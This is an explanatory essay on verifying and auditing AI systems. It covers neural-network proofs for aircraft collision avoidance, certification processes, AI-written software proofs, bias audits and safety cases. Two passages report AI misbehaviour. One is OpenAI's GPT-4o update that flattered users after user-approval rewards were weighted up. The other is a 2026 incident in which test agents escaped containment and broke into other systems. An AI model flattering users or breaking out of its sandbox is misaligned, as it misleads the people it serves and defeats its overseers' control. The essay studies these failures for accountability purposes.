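For photographs, a common measure of distance is the largest change to any one colour value. Colour values usually have 256 levels, so with ε = 2/255 the proof covers every picture in which each value differs from the original by at most two levels. A colour photograph 32 pixels on each side has 3,072 values and up to 5³⁰⁷² such variants, or about 10²¹⁴⁷, so testing them all is impossible.

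Such proofs are possible because many networks use a simple function in each neuron. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone, so each ReLU is either off or on. As long as none switches, the whole network is a linear formula, which standard algorithms can check quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

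Verification tools avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLUs. One ReLU receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU can reach 1, so a crude bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the property. The tool therefore considers two cases. If x is positive, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative or zero, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

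### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Its inputs are the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

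Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that simulations could not rule out wrong advice from a network between the points tested. They built a tool of the same name on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only after several repairs have failed, and in practice it never had to split most of them.

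Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Held on 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
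| The network never advises "clear" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Held on all |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each | 4 held, 1 failed, 1 ran out of time |

The 35 failures came from a problem with the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear" a poor score even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers later judged this acceptable. The single failure in the last row was a real fault. Reluplex produced an input for which the network contradicted the original table, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had also shown. The plan was to retrain the network.

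Katz and colleagues also tested one network's robustness around five arbitrary input points. For one of them, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any input value altered the advice, but they found a change within 0.05 that did. People still have to decide how much robustness is enough at each point.

These results resemble the evidence an engineer would want for a rudder, because they include a written requirement, a check that covers every case, and a specific counterexample when the check fails. But the proofs have two gaps. Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, and although it monitors the rounding error, this does not strictly guarantee a correct result. The properties also concern only the advice. Proving that an aircraft which follows the advice will avoid a collision would require a model of how both aircraft move, and that was left for later work.

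### Guarantees from added noise

Researchers can get a guarantee for larger image classifiers without analysing the weights if they change how the system reaches its answer. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer. The noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can then alter the photograph without changing the answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer is the same for every photograph within a distance

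R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Moving the photograph by a distance d moves its noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the leader's position on the curve by d/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, so the two positions are equal when d equals R.

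If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. By the 3/n rule, 300 noisy copies that all get the same answer would support these values with 95% confidence.

A radius of 1.16 is small. A standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. If all of them changed equally, each could move by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in brightness, before the image left the guaranteed region. A single value could instead change from 0 to 1, but that would leave little room to change any others. Within a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers on 49% of ImageNet photographs.

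A robust answer can also be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the same calculation to pictures altered to fool a network, and measures how much further each picture can be changed while the network is still certain to make the mistake.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the largest network in the latest one is an image classifier with 138 million weights. That is about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. Verification gets harder with more inputs as well as more weights. One benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million weights, but each takes only five numbers as input.

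The competition also includes two image classifiers that are transformers, the architecture behind language models. They have only 68,000 and 76,000 weights because the team that proposed them reduced the number of layers to make verification manageable. Even on unaltered photographs, they are right only about 60% and 62% of the time.

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The proposers chose many of these problems to be hard but solvable, so the 94% success rate does not apply to networks in general. Networks trained to be provably robust tend to be less accurate. One such network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and a tool could prove 66.0% of its answers correct and robust at ε = 2/255. For ε = 8/255, the corresponding network's figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

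The tools have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, but the tool in fourth place gave 94. The organisers already require counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network, but they usually have no independent way to check a tool's report that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues therefore want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can verify.

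### Why language models resist proof

A language model with a trillion weights is more than 7,000 times as large as the biggest network in the competition. Transformers also combine numbers in more complicated ways than ReLU networks, which makes the bounds harder to calculate. A model writes its answer one token at a time and feeds each token back in, so a property of a long answer depends on thousands of connected runs of the network. Researchers have begun work on verifying large GPT models, but better tools would address only these computational difficulties.

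The other difficulty is deciding what to prove. Changing each pixel slightly almost never changes what a photograph shows, so it is sensible to require local robustness, meaning that a classifier's output stays the same under such changes. Text has no similarly simple measure of distance that tracks meaning. "Take the tablets with alcohol" and "take the tablets without alcohol" differ by a few letters but call for different replies, while two long questions with no words in common may call for the same reply.

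One benchmark in the competition offers a partial solution. It uses two networks with about 4,000 weights each that sort sentences sent to chatbots, for example by recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, a point in 30-dimensional space. The proposers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained all their points. The tools then had to prove that every one of the infinitely many points in the box gets the right classification. A successful proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it doesn't check the language model that supplied the numbers.

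Nobody has a mathematical definition for most of what people want from a chatbot, such as a fair summary of a patient's history or honest advice, so there is no exact property to prove. Developers can state some narrower rules exactly, but it is usually easier to enforce such a rule with a separate program, like the one that checks summaries for missing allergies, than to prove that the model always obeys it.

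### One failure in a billion hours

Under guidance from American and European aviation regulators, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Regulators look at how people developed conventional software instead of demanding that evidence. For the most critical programs, developers must trace the code back to written requirements, test it against those requirements, and show that the tests exercise every decision in the code. This last demand means little for a neural network because, as Boiten argued, every input involves the whole network.

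EASA, the European regulator, designed learning assurance to fill this gap. The process in its 2024 concept paper adds these steps to ordinary development:

1. The developer defines the conditions in which the network must work, such as the range of altitudes, weather and lighting.
2. The developer shows that the data represents those conditions, and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
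3. The developer records and justifies the architecture and training settings, then trains the network.
4. The developer estimates how much worse the network could do on new data, and checks that small disturbances do not upset it.
5. After converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer, the developer verifies it again, since conversion can change its behaviour.

These steps create records that an investigator could use to hold someone accountable, much like the design records Kroll wants. They do not make the billion-hour figure easier to reach, and theorists' guarantees for large networks are usually too loose to help with step 4.

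Robustness proofs could strengthen the fourth and fifth steps. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace contributed three networks to the verification competition. The networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, and each has between 60,000 and 262,000 weights. Collins asks the tools to prove, for example, that sensor readings in a given range always lead to an estimate in the expected range. It hopes such checks will help show that a network has no unintended functions, which certification authorities need to know.

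Industry has been slower to agree on a common procedure. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write a process standard for machine learning in aircraft (SAE ARP6983, EUROCAE ED-324). The standard was still a draft in 2025, and the group had limited its first edition to networks that stop learning before they enter service. Without a recognised standard, a developer has to agree with the regulator on acceptable evidence for each project.

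### Certifying the product instead of the model

The target of one failure in a billion hours applies to what happens to the aircraft, so a network need not meet it alone. Engineers can add a monitor that checks the network's output and switches to a simpler backup if the output is unsafe. This follows Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to aim for safe use of AI.

Suppose a network gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 flight hours, and its monitor misses one in 100,000 pieces of dangerous advice. If the failures are independent, dangerous advice gets through about once in a billion hours. Testing could support each figure separately, with about 30,000 hours without a failure for the network and 300,000 trials without a failure for the monitor.

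The calculation depends heavily on the network and the monitor failing independently. If fog blinds a camera that both use, they may fail together. If the monitor misses one in 100 of the mistakes the network actually makes, dangerous advice gets through once in a million hours, a thousand times too often. The system also needs something safe to switch to. A drone on the ground can stop, but one about to collide in midair needs other advice. For ACAS Xu, designers could keep the parts of the old table that cover situations where they cannot prove that the networks agree with it.

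A monitor is also much easier to prove correct than a network, because it can be a short program with an exact specification. Until recently, the main obstacle to such proofs was the amount of work they required.

### AI-written proofs about ordinary software

Experts have usually needed years to formally verify a program. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude can now do much of this work. Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a formal verification start-up, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

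Claude's proofs started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs will finish without a crash, memory error or failed check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, and the proofs cover all of them, while a fuzz test could only sample them.

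The proofs concern the compiled machine code, so they do not rely on the compiler that translated it from source code. They run to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an account of the project on the Russian technology site OpenNET. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

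Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, but a small program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Neither the model's trial and error nor its opaque weights weaken the result. This is a good argument that an opaque system can produce work an engineer could vouch for.

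Google DeepMind applied the same idea to the code behind Signal, a messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about security properties of Signal's main library. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify those properties and describe how the processor behaves, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. An agent wrote the specifications with guidance from people. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than the RISC-V processors in Anthropic's project but much more common.

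A proof checker cannot verify that a specification matches what people meant. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to examine CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs together with proofs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this service, but the CLEVER audit supports their conclusion.

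The assumptions matter as much as the specification. Anthropic's proofs do not cover programs that do several things at once, libraries loaded while a program is running, or faulty hardware. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs. A customer who hears the phrase should ask which properties the developer proved, and for what model of the computer, so that whoever approved the specification can answer for it.

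None of these projects proves anything about Claude's own weights. Even if a developer proved that the software running a language model never crashes, the model could still leave a patient's allergy out of a summary. The hospital could now afford a verified monitor, and could ask for a proof that it flags every summary that omits an entry from the patient's allergy field. The proof would not help a patient whose notes say only that she "came out in hives after amoxicillin", because the specification covers only the allergy field.

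## Audits and incidents in systems already in use

Once a system is in use, people can compare its decisions with what happened afterwards, which is part of what Kroll calls extensional understanding. Journalists, academics and regulators have done this for systems used in courts, face recognition, hiring and driverless cars. A few companies have published accounts of their own failures.

### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

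COMPAS uses a questionnaire to give arrested people a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It isn't deep learning, but the arithmetic of its mistakes applies to any program that sorts people by risk. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters obtained the scores in a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked whom the police arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Their figures cover 6,150 Black and white defendants:

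| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk, among those not re-arrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored as low risk, among those re-arrested (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Re-arrested, among those scored as higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

A Black defendant who was not re-arrested was about twice as likely as a white one to have received a higher-risk score. ProPublica called this bias. The score's maker, now named Equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had not allowed for the two groups' different re-arrest rates. It thought the fair test was precision, which was nearly the same for both groups.

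Both sides had calculated something real, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two tests conflict. One equation links all four rows of the table:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different re-arrest rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the score has 60% precision and a 35% miss rate for both. In the first group, police will re-arrest 500 people, and the score correctly flags 325 of them. Those 325 must make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags about 217 people, or 43% of the 500 who won't be re-arrested. In the second group, police will re-arrest 400 people. The score correctly flags 260 of them and wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600, or 29%.

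The county could close this gap only by creating another. If it flagged fewer people in the first group until the false positive rate there was also 29%, and kept the precision at 60%, it would miss 57% of the people in that group who are later re-arrested. (With the real Broward figures, Chouldechova puts the equivalent miss rate for Black defendants at around 70%.) Or it could set the false positive rate and the miss rate at 35% for both groups. A higher-risk score would then mean a 65% chance of re-arrest in one group and 55% in the other, and a judge who didn't know this would misread it. Chouldechova thinks this second option may sometimes be the best, and notes that a county could achieve it by using a different cutoff for each group.

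Understanding the program better would not remove the conflict, because the same equation applies to any model whose predictions are imperfect, whether it is a neural network or a model that anyone can read. The audit exposed a choice about who should bear the harm from mistakes. Further measurement cannot settle that choice, so somebody has to make it and defend it.

The audit also depends on arrest records, while a judge wants to know about offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, policing accounts for part of the difference in re-arrest rates.

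ProPublica made a mistake of its own, which others could find because it had published its data. It kept some re-arrested people whom it had followed for less than two years, but dropped comparable people who had not been re-arrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that the overall re-arrest rate should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%. The mistake changes the precision figures but hardly affects the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who were not re-arrested, or the miss rate, which is calculated only among people who were.

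### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) audited three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Common test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs made these errors:

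| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of almost 94% for a program that misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. The same pattern appeared in the South African pictures, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. This makes it less likely that poor photographs caused the errors, though the pictures from some African parliaments were less uniform.

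The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. All three companies released new versions, and researchers repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Overall error rates had also fallen, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement for darker-skinned women was not offset by more errors for other groups. The researchers also tested two companies that were not in the first audit. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. How those two performed in 2017 is unknown, but their 2018 results were much like those of the other three before the audit.

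IBM and Face++ said they used deep learning, and IBM, Microsoft and Kairos stressed the importance of better training data. So once someone has measured a serious fault in an opaque product and publicly named the company, the developer can repair the fault within months without a theory of how the product works.

The extent of the repair is less clear, because a company could have used the detail in the original paper to rebuild the test and train for it. A 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST looked at a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and found that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

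Companies can also choose which answers to count when they report an error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of what the follow-up found. It had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. A customer whose software has to give an answer for every photograph would have seen the higher rate.

### New York City's hiring law

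No law had required the face-recognition companies to test their products or respond to the results. New York City tried to make audits compulsory for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use such software to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results on their websites and notify applicants.

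The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the number.

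For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers could not tell whether the others had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for instance if its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so two firms could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law or might not use such a tool at all, and the paper is named after this uncertainty. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

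The published audits probably give too favourable a picture. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a clear incentive to withhold a bad result, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while posting the result could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

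The law also places its duties on the employer, who usually rents the tool from a vendor. Neither the employer nor its auditor can normally inspect the vendor's training data or the workings of the model. If an audit finds a problem, the employer has to publish it but often cannot fix it.

Enforcement depended on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department's reviewers had neither followed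 its written procedure nor consulted the city's technology office.

The department could have found most of those problems by reading public documents. It has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns employers that the department's new commissioner, who has a larger budget and a new team of data analysts, has made algorithmic decisions a priority.

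### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

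OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that rate each answer on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The balance between these signals shapes the finished model. The April update combined several changes, one of which added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

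Changes that are harmless separately can make a model sycophantic when combined. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. A team could test two changes that each raise the weight of users' approval by 20 percentage points, find no harm in either, and get a sycophantic model by combining them.

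The update passed most of its checks. It generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But measuring whether users like the answers is a poor way to catch a model that has learned to please them. The A/B test used much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so it was likely to miss the same problems.

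OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy, but none of the checks before release measured it. In the terms of NASA's guidance, OpenAI had a requirement and no step to verify it. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

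The company watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Airlines flying Boeing planes had to wait years for a redesigned rudder, while OpenAI replaced a faulty product for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. OpenAI could do this because the model runs on computers it manages and the old weights were still available. A developer that lets people download its weights can't do the same. Going back to an earlier version also doesn't help anyone who has already acted on bad advice.

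OpenAI had much less control over what its training would produce. It did not predict the change and explained it only tentatively afterwards, writing that each alteration "may have played a part". It described no ablation to measure how much each one had contributed, an experiment an engineer would want before adding the next reward signal.

The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin, but compared the longer one to a good postmortem of the kind companies write after their servers fail (Willison, 2025). The longer statement contains most of what an accountable actor must explain under Bovens's definition. In it, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems of behaviour block a release even when the evidence is only testers' impressions, and to announce even small updates. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, judged its own conduct and set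 its own remedies, whereas in the NTSB's investigation of the rudder, an outside body gathered the evidence and a regulator imposed the remedy.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxis are the strongest evidence that people can run a learned system to something like an engineering standard. The cars rely heavily on neural networks and carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

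*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers the first 56.7 million of those miles. It compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, which it calculates from police reports and state data on miles driven. It also separates crashes into 11 types, so that readers can see a weakness in, say, collisions with cyclists even if the average is good. Waymo's published comparisons count every crash its cars are involved in, whoever was at fault.

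A record of 56.7 million miles is long enough to rule out luck for common kinds of crash. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 227 over that distance. A fleet with 80% fewer would have about 45, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has now checked the result in its own study, published in July 2026. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Insurers have good reason to want an accurate figure because they pay for the crashes.

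Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied between cities. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The cars may do worse there, or the records may differ. If the police in one city record fewer minor collisions, human drivers there will look safer than they are. A company that wants to open in a new city therefore can't rely only on its average from other cities.

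Critics also object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. A Streetsblog USA article, as its title suggests, considers that standard far too low. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a company's robotaxis could beat it and still do worse than a sober professional. Aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate for automatic systems rather than comparing them with a typical pilot.

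Deaths are too rare to conclude much about them from the record yet. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, even if no Waymo car had been in a fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the rate of such crashes could only be put below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software many times over those miles, so the early miles are weaker evidence about today's cars.

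Even so, this record is much better evidence than anyone has for a chatbot. Waymo limits its cars to particular areas, much as EASA's learning assurance would require, so the evidence comes from the conditions in which people use the product. Everybody agrees that a crash is a failure, and outsiders can count both crashes and miles. The record describes a whole vehicle, with several sensors and other safeguards around the networks, and it covers only situations the cars have met so far. Boiten could raise both limits as objections, and a careful operator would plan for them, but they don't cancel out the four-fifths reduction in injury crashes.

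A hospital that wanted similar evidence about its summarising model would first have to agree with the developer on what counts as a harmful omission, then regularly check a sample of summaries against the original notes and publish how often such omissions occur. It would also need the same figure for summaries written by doctors, which few hospitals are likely to have.

### Agents that left their test environments

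Waymo's evidence depends on the company controlling where its cars go. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed a failure of that kind of control, in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other computer systems.

The public knows about these incidents because the companies reported them. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). European law now lets the Commission evaluate such models and fine their developers.

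As in the dispute over UnitedHealth's algorithm, the companies can answer such questions without explaining any weights. They can say which systems an agent could reach during a test, who approved that access, what monitoring was in place and how long it took someone to notice.

It is less clear whether the companies must answer for intrusions by agents they are testing. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. A legislature might reasonably exempt research on the assumption that experiments stay in the laboratory. If the lawyers are right, rules that apply once an agent is on sale would not cover an intrusion during testing, even though the owner of the other system would suffer the same harm.

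## Safety cases and review by outsiders

When the European Commission asks a company how it contains its models, someone has to decide whether the answers are good enough. In some older industries, the operator of a dangerous plant must write its own safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI companies have begun to publish similar documents about their models, and outsiders have begun to review these documents.

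### A tree of claims

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. At the top is the claim that the system is safe enough. Below it are narrower claims that together should imply the top one, and each of these needs evidence. Suppose the hospital wants to show that its summarising model, together with the program that checks for missing allergies, is safe to use. Its tree might look like this:

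- Fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 reaches a doctor without an allergy that the notes mention.
  - The model omits an allergy from fewer than 1 summary in 1,000. *Evidence:* nurses checked 3,000 randomly chosen summaries and found no omissions.
  - The checking program misses fewer than 1 omission in 100. *Evidence:* staff deleted an allergy from each of 300 summaries, and the program caught every deletion.
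  - The model's own omissions are no harder to catch than the ones staff made. *Evidence:* the hospital's engineers think this is likely.
  - The model and the notes will stay much the same. *Evidence:* the supplier has promised not to change the model without warning, and nurses will check 300 new summaries a month.

These claims support the top one by multiplication, since 1/1,000 times 1/100 is 1/100,000. But even if the hospital is 95% sure of each of the four claims, it may be only 80% sure that all four are true.

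The third claim is the weakest because nobody has measured anything to support it. The program reads only the allergy field. Staff probably deleted allergies that appeared there, but the model may more often miss the ones that doctors mention in passing. If half of the model's omissions are of that kind, the program will miss at least half of all omissions, and the rate could be about 1 in 2,000, fifty times what the hospital claimed. The monthly check would find such an omission only about once every seven months. A nurse who read the tree could spot this gap without knowing anything about neural networks.

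### Reactors, oil platforms and the Nimrod

Britain began to license nuclear sites in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale, and its inspectors came to expect a written safety case from each operator. The method spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Since the 1990s, no oil platform in British waters has been allowed to operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to show how the goal will be met. Civil aviation relies more on detailed rules, but the FAA also puts the burden of proof on manufacturers when it requires them to show that an aeroplane can survive a jammed rudder.

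This approach suits a new technology because work can start without a complete rulebook. It also depends heavily on the honesty and imagination of whoever writes the case. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that competent work on it would have revealed the fire risk, which came from fuel pipes close to a very hot air duct. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards on its list "open". According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

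Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the method makes this mistake more likely. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to start by assuming that the system is dangerous and look for ways it could cause an accident. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" for much the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to add their doubts, known as defeaters, to the tree and answer each one. In the hospital's tree, a defeater would be "the program can't read allergies recorded outside the allergy field".

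### Model cards, internal audits and system cards

Some of the evidence for a safety case comes from records that developers keep anyway. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed that every released model come with a model card, a short document that describes what the model is for, what it is not for, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A card for Microsoft's face program would have shown buyers its error rate for darker-skinned women alongside its much lower overall error rate.

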